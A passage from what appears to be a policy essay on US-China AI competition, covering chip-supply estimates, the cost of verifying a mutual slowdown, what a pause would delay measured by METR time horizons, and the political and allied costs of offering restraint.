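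Comparing Nvidia with Huawei is also an imperfect way to compare the two countries. Nvidia sells chips worldwide, American companies use chips designed by Google and Amazon, and China has other chipmakers. Chinese companies also use foreign chips, including some they rent or smuggle. IDC did not say which models made up Nvidia's 678,000 shipments to China, or whether they included the newest banned chips.

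Other estimates show a smaller American advantage because they count older or foreign chips. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million.

| Estimate | What it compares | US advantage |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Number of AI chips in each country at the end of 2025 | About 3 times |
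| Somala and Bye | Computing power of the chips Nvidia and Huawei make in 2026 | About 25 times |
| IFP, without exports or smuggling | Computing power each country gets from chips made in 2026 | 21–49 times |
| IFP, with unlimited H200 sales | The same | 1.2–6.7 times |
| Rhodium Group | American capacity and what Chinese companies could use in 2027 | 7 times under looser controls, 12 under strict ones |

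The CSIS figure understates the gap in computing power because it counts a weak chip the same as a strong one. The ratios for new chips are more useful for judging how quickly the gap is growing. But a secret Chinese programme could use old, smuggled and rented chips as well as Huawei's latest ones, so American officials preparing for Chinese cheating should not rely on a ratio of 25.

### The cost of preparing an offer

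Verification work costs money before China has agreed to anything. IFP wants Congress to give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, which would lead much of this work alongside its other duties. Taxpayers would pay for it, but the amount is small compared with chip sales. A 25% charge on the full price of the $2.4 billion in chips that Nvidia sold to China would raise $600 million, enough to fund that budget for seven years.

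Skilled people may be harder to find than money. Engineers who can test a secure chip or design an inspection could instead be protecting American models from theft. A working agreement would require many more of these engineers, bring the continuing cost of monitoring that Gan estimates, and risk exposing secrets. Washington would not face these additional burdens if China refused.

A country can offer restraint without losing bargaining power, but careless concessions use it up. Rhodium Group reports that Trump's officials lifted the H20 ban and only then claimed that they had always meant it as a bargaining chip. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the reversal was in return for rare-earth magnets, although Bessent had told the Senate that there would be no such trade. Washington did not get any restraint in AI development in return.

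Waiting can also mean losing bargaining power. In December 2025, IFP said Huawei did not plan to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. Once Huawei does, and can make enough of its own chips, permission to buy H200s will be worth much less to Beijing, which is a reason to make the offer soon.

### What a pause would delay

If China accepted, both countries would get stronger AI later. METR's measure of progress, the time horizon, gives some idea of how far a delay would set them back. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that time horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

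If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in t months. A six-month pause would forgo roughly a threefold rise. The best public models can now complete tasks of up to about 27 hours, and without the pause they would reach about 86 hours, or nearly eleven working days. At that rate, a three-month lead corresponds to a factor of about 1.8, and Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model corresponds to a factor of about 1.3.

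Policymakers need recent figures to judge how much progress a pause would sacrifice. In August, IFP's report on pacing assumed that the length of tasks AI models can handle doubles about every seven months, so a six-month pause would forgo only a 1.8-fold increase. At the faster recent rate, the same pause would forgo more, but the case for one is also stronger, because the newest models can handle tasks 1.8 times as long by the time a three-month safety test ends.

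A pause would mostly delay progress rather than prevent it. If the old trend resumed after six months, models would reach each level six months later than they would have without the pause. Much of the harm would fall on people who could have used the stronger models, such as patients waiting for a new drug. Investors would also wait longer for a return, although companies could keep selling access to existing models. A burst of progress after the pause, driven by unused computing power, would reduce the economic cost of the delay but increase the danger.

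A country whose models can do tasks 1.8 times as long does not have 1.8 times the national power, whether that means military strength or economic output. METR's time horizons mostly cover software work and are based on a 50% success rate, which may be too low for controlling a weapon or a factory. They also leave out how many copies of a model a country can run and how well its companies and armed forces use them. China could gain more by using slightly older models throughout its industries than the United States gains from having the newest ones. But a small lead could matter a great deal if only the newest model can break into an important military network.

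### Allies, companies and voters

American controls also burden foreign companies, which have little say in them. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), November's chip rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries, but exempts qualifying buyers whose parent companies are headquartered in the United States, as long as the seller reports the sale. A Malaysian data-centre company may therefore need a licence when an American-owned competitor in the same city does not.

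The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. Bessent therefore has influence over both the pressure and the AI talks, which could help him make a deal. But his influence over both also gives the Malaysian company reason to suspect that Washington might trade the rule away after the company has lost its Chinese customers.

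Close allies could have a similar complaint. In 2025, US officials drafted a measure to force Japan and the Netherlands to follow American restrictions on servicing chip-making machines in China's advanced plants, according to Rhodium Group. Both governments would resent it if Washington then relaxed the controls for China. Agreeing on the terms with them beforehand would help, but it would also give them time to object.

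At home, a president who made the offer would face opposition from two sides. People who want to win the AI race would object to any promise to slow down, as Trump and Bessent already have. Supporters of an immediate pause would object that American companies were still racing while waiting for China. Each group could support half the policy, but the president would need enough people in each to accept the half they oppose.

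Polls give little guidance on how voters would react. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys in which Americans are increasingly worried about AI, but people who are worried may not support a deal with China, since they could want AI to slow down and also want America to stay ahead. Pollsters could get more useful answers by asking about a mutual slowdown with inspections and specifying what would happen to the export controls.

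Avoiding the subject also carries a political risk. IFP warns that disruption from AI could lead to hasty measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. Such a ban would stop companies from building capacity for ordinary customers as well as for dangerous research. A prepared plan for a limited slowdown would give politicians an alternative if a serious accident made voters demand action.

### What Washington could recover if China refused

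Adding the offer costs little compared with keeping the lead, and the United States could recover much of what it spent on preparation:

| Cost | Who bears it | Does the offer add to it? | Recoverable if China refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less time for safety work | Everyone a dangerous model could harm | No | No |
| Lost chip sales | Nvidia's shareholders, the US government, Chinese buyers | No | Only future sales, and only if both governments allow them |
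| Growth of China's chip industry | Nvidia, future American governments | No | No |
| Verification work | Taxpayers | Yes | Mostly, if the tools have other uses |
| Delay | AI users and investors | Yes, if China accepts | Washington has not yet paid it |
| Early relief from controls | The United States and its allies | Only if Washington gives it first | Partly for rented chips, hardly at all for chips it has sold |
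| Political goodwill | The president, allies | Yes | Uncertain |

IFP recommends preparations that cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research turns out to be less dangerous than people fear. Much of the verification work could meet that standard. Methods for locating chips would help catch smugglers, and seals that show tampering would help companies protect their models. A better AI testing body would be useful for American models whether or not China signed an agreement.

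In Gan's main case, a one-sided American pause of a year is almost as safe as a joint one, so it improves safety much more, and more certainly, than an offer of restraint can. But the delay begins at once, and because the American lead is now three months, China could be well ahead by the end of the pause. The United States could not recover the lost months by restarting its research. Competing without making an offer avoids both the delay and the modest effort of preparing one, but gives up the chance of a mutual slowdown.

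Cheaper preparation would strengthen the case for hedging. In the invented scores used earlier to compare these policies, the hedge gets 50 against a dominance-seeking China and competing alone gets 60. If Washington spent money only on useful preparations until China replied, the hedge's score might rise to 58. The hedge would then beat competing alone whenever the probability that China seeks security was above about 0.05, instead of 0.2.

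Low costs help even more if China doesn't believe the offer. With the original scores, a disbelieved hedge was never the best policy. If it scores 58 against a dominance-seeking China, it is the best of the three policies when the probability that China seeks security is between about 0.29 and 0.56. It still scores only 45 against a security-seeking China, but an official who is unsure about China's intentions now loses very little by trying it.

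The drawback is that Chinese leaders can also see how little the United States is risking. A government that never meant to slow down might still develop chip-tracking tools, because they would help it enforce export controls. To persuade Chinese leaders, the United States would eventually have to risk something it would forfeit if it broke its promise, such as the deposit with a neutral body described earlier. It could wait until the tools worked and Chinese officials had shown interest in using them.
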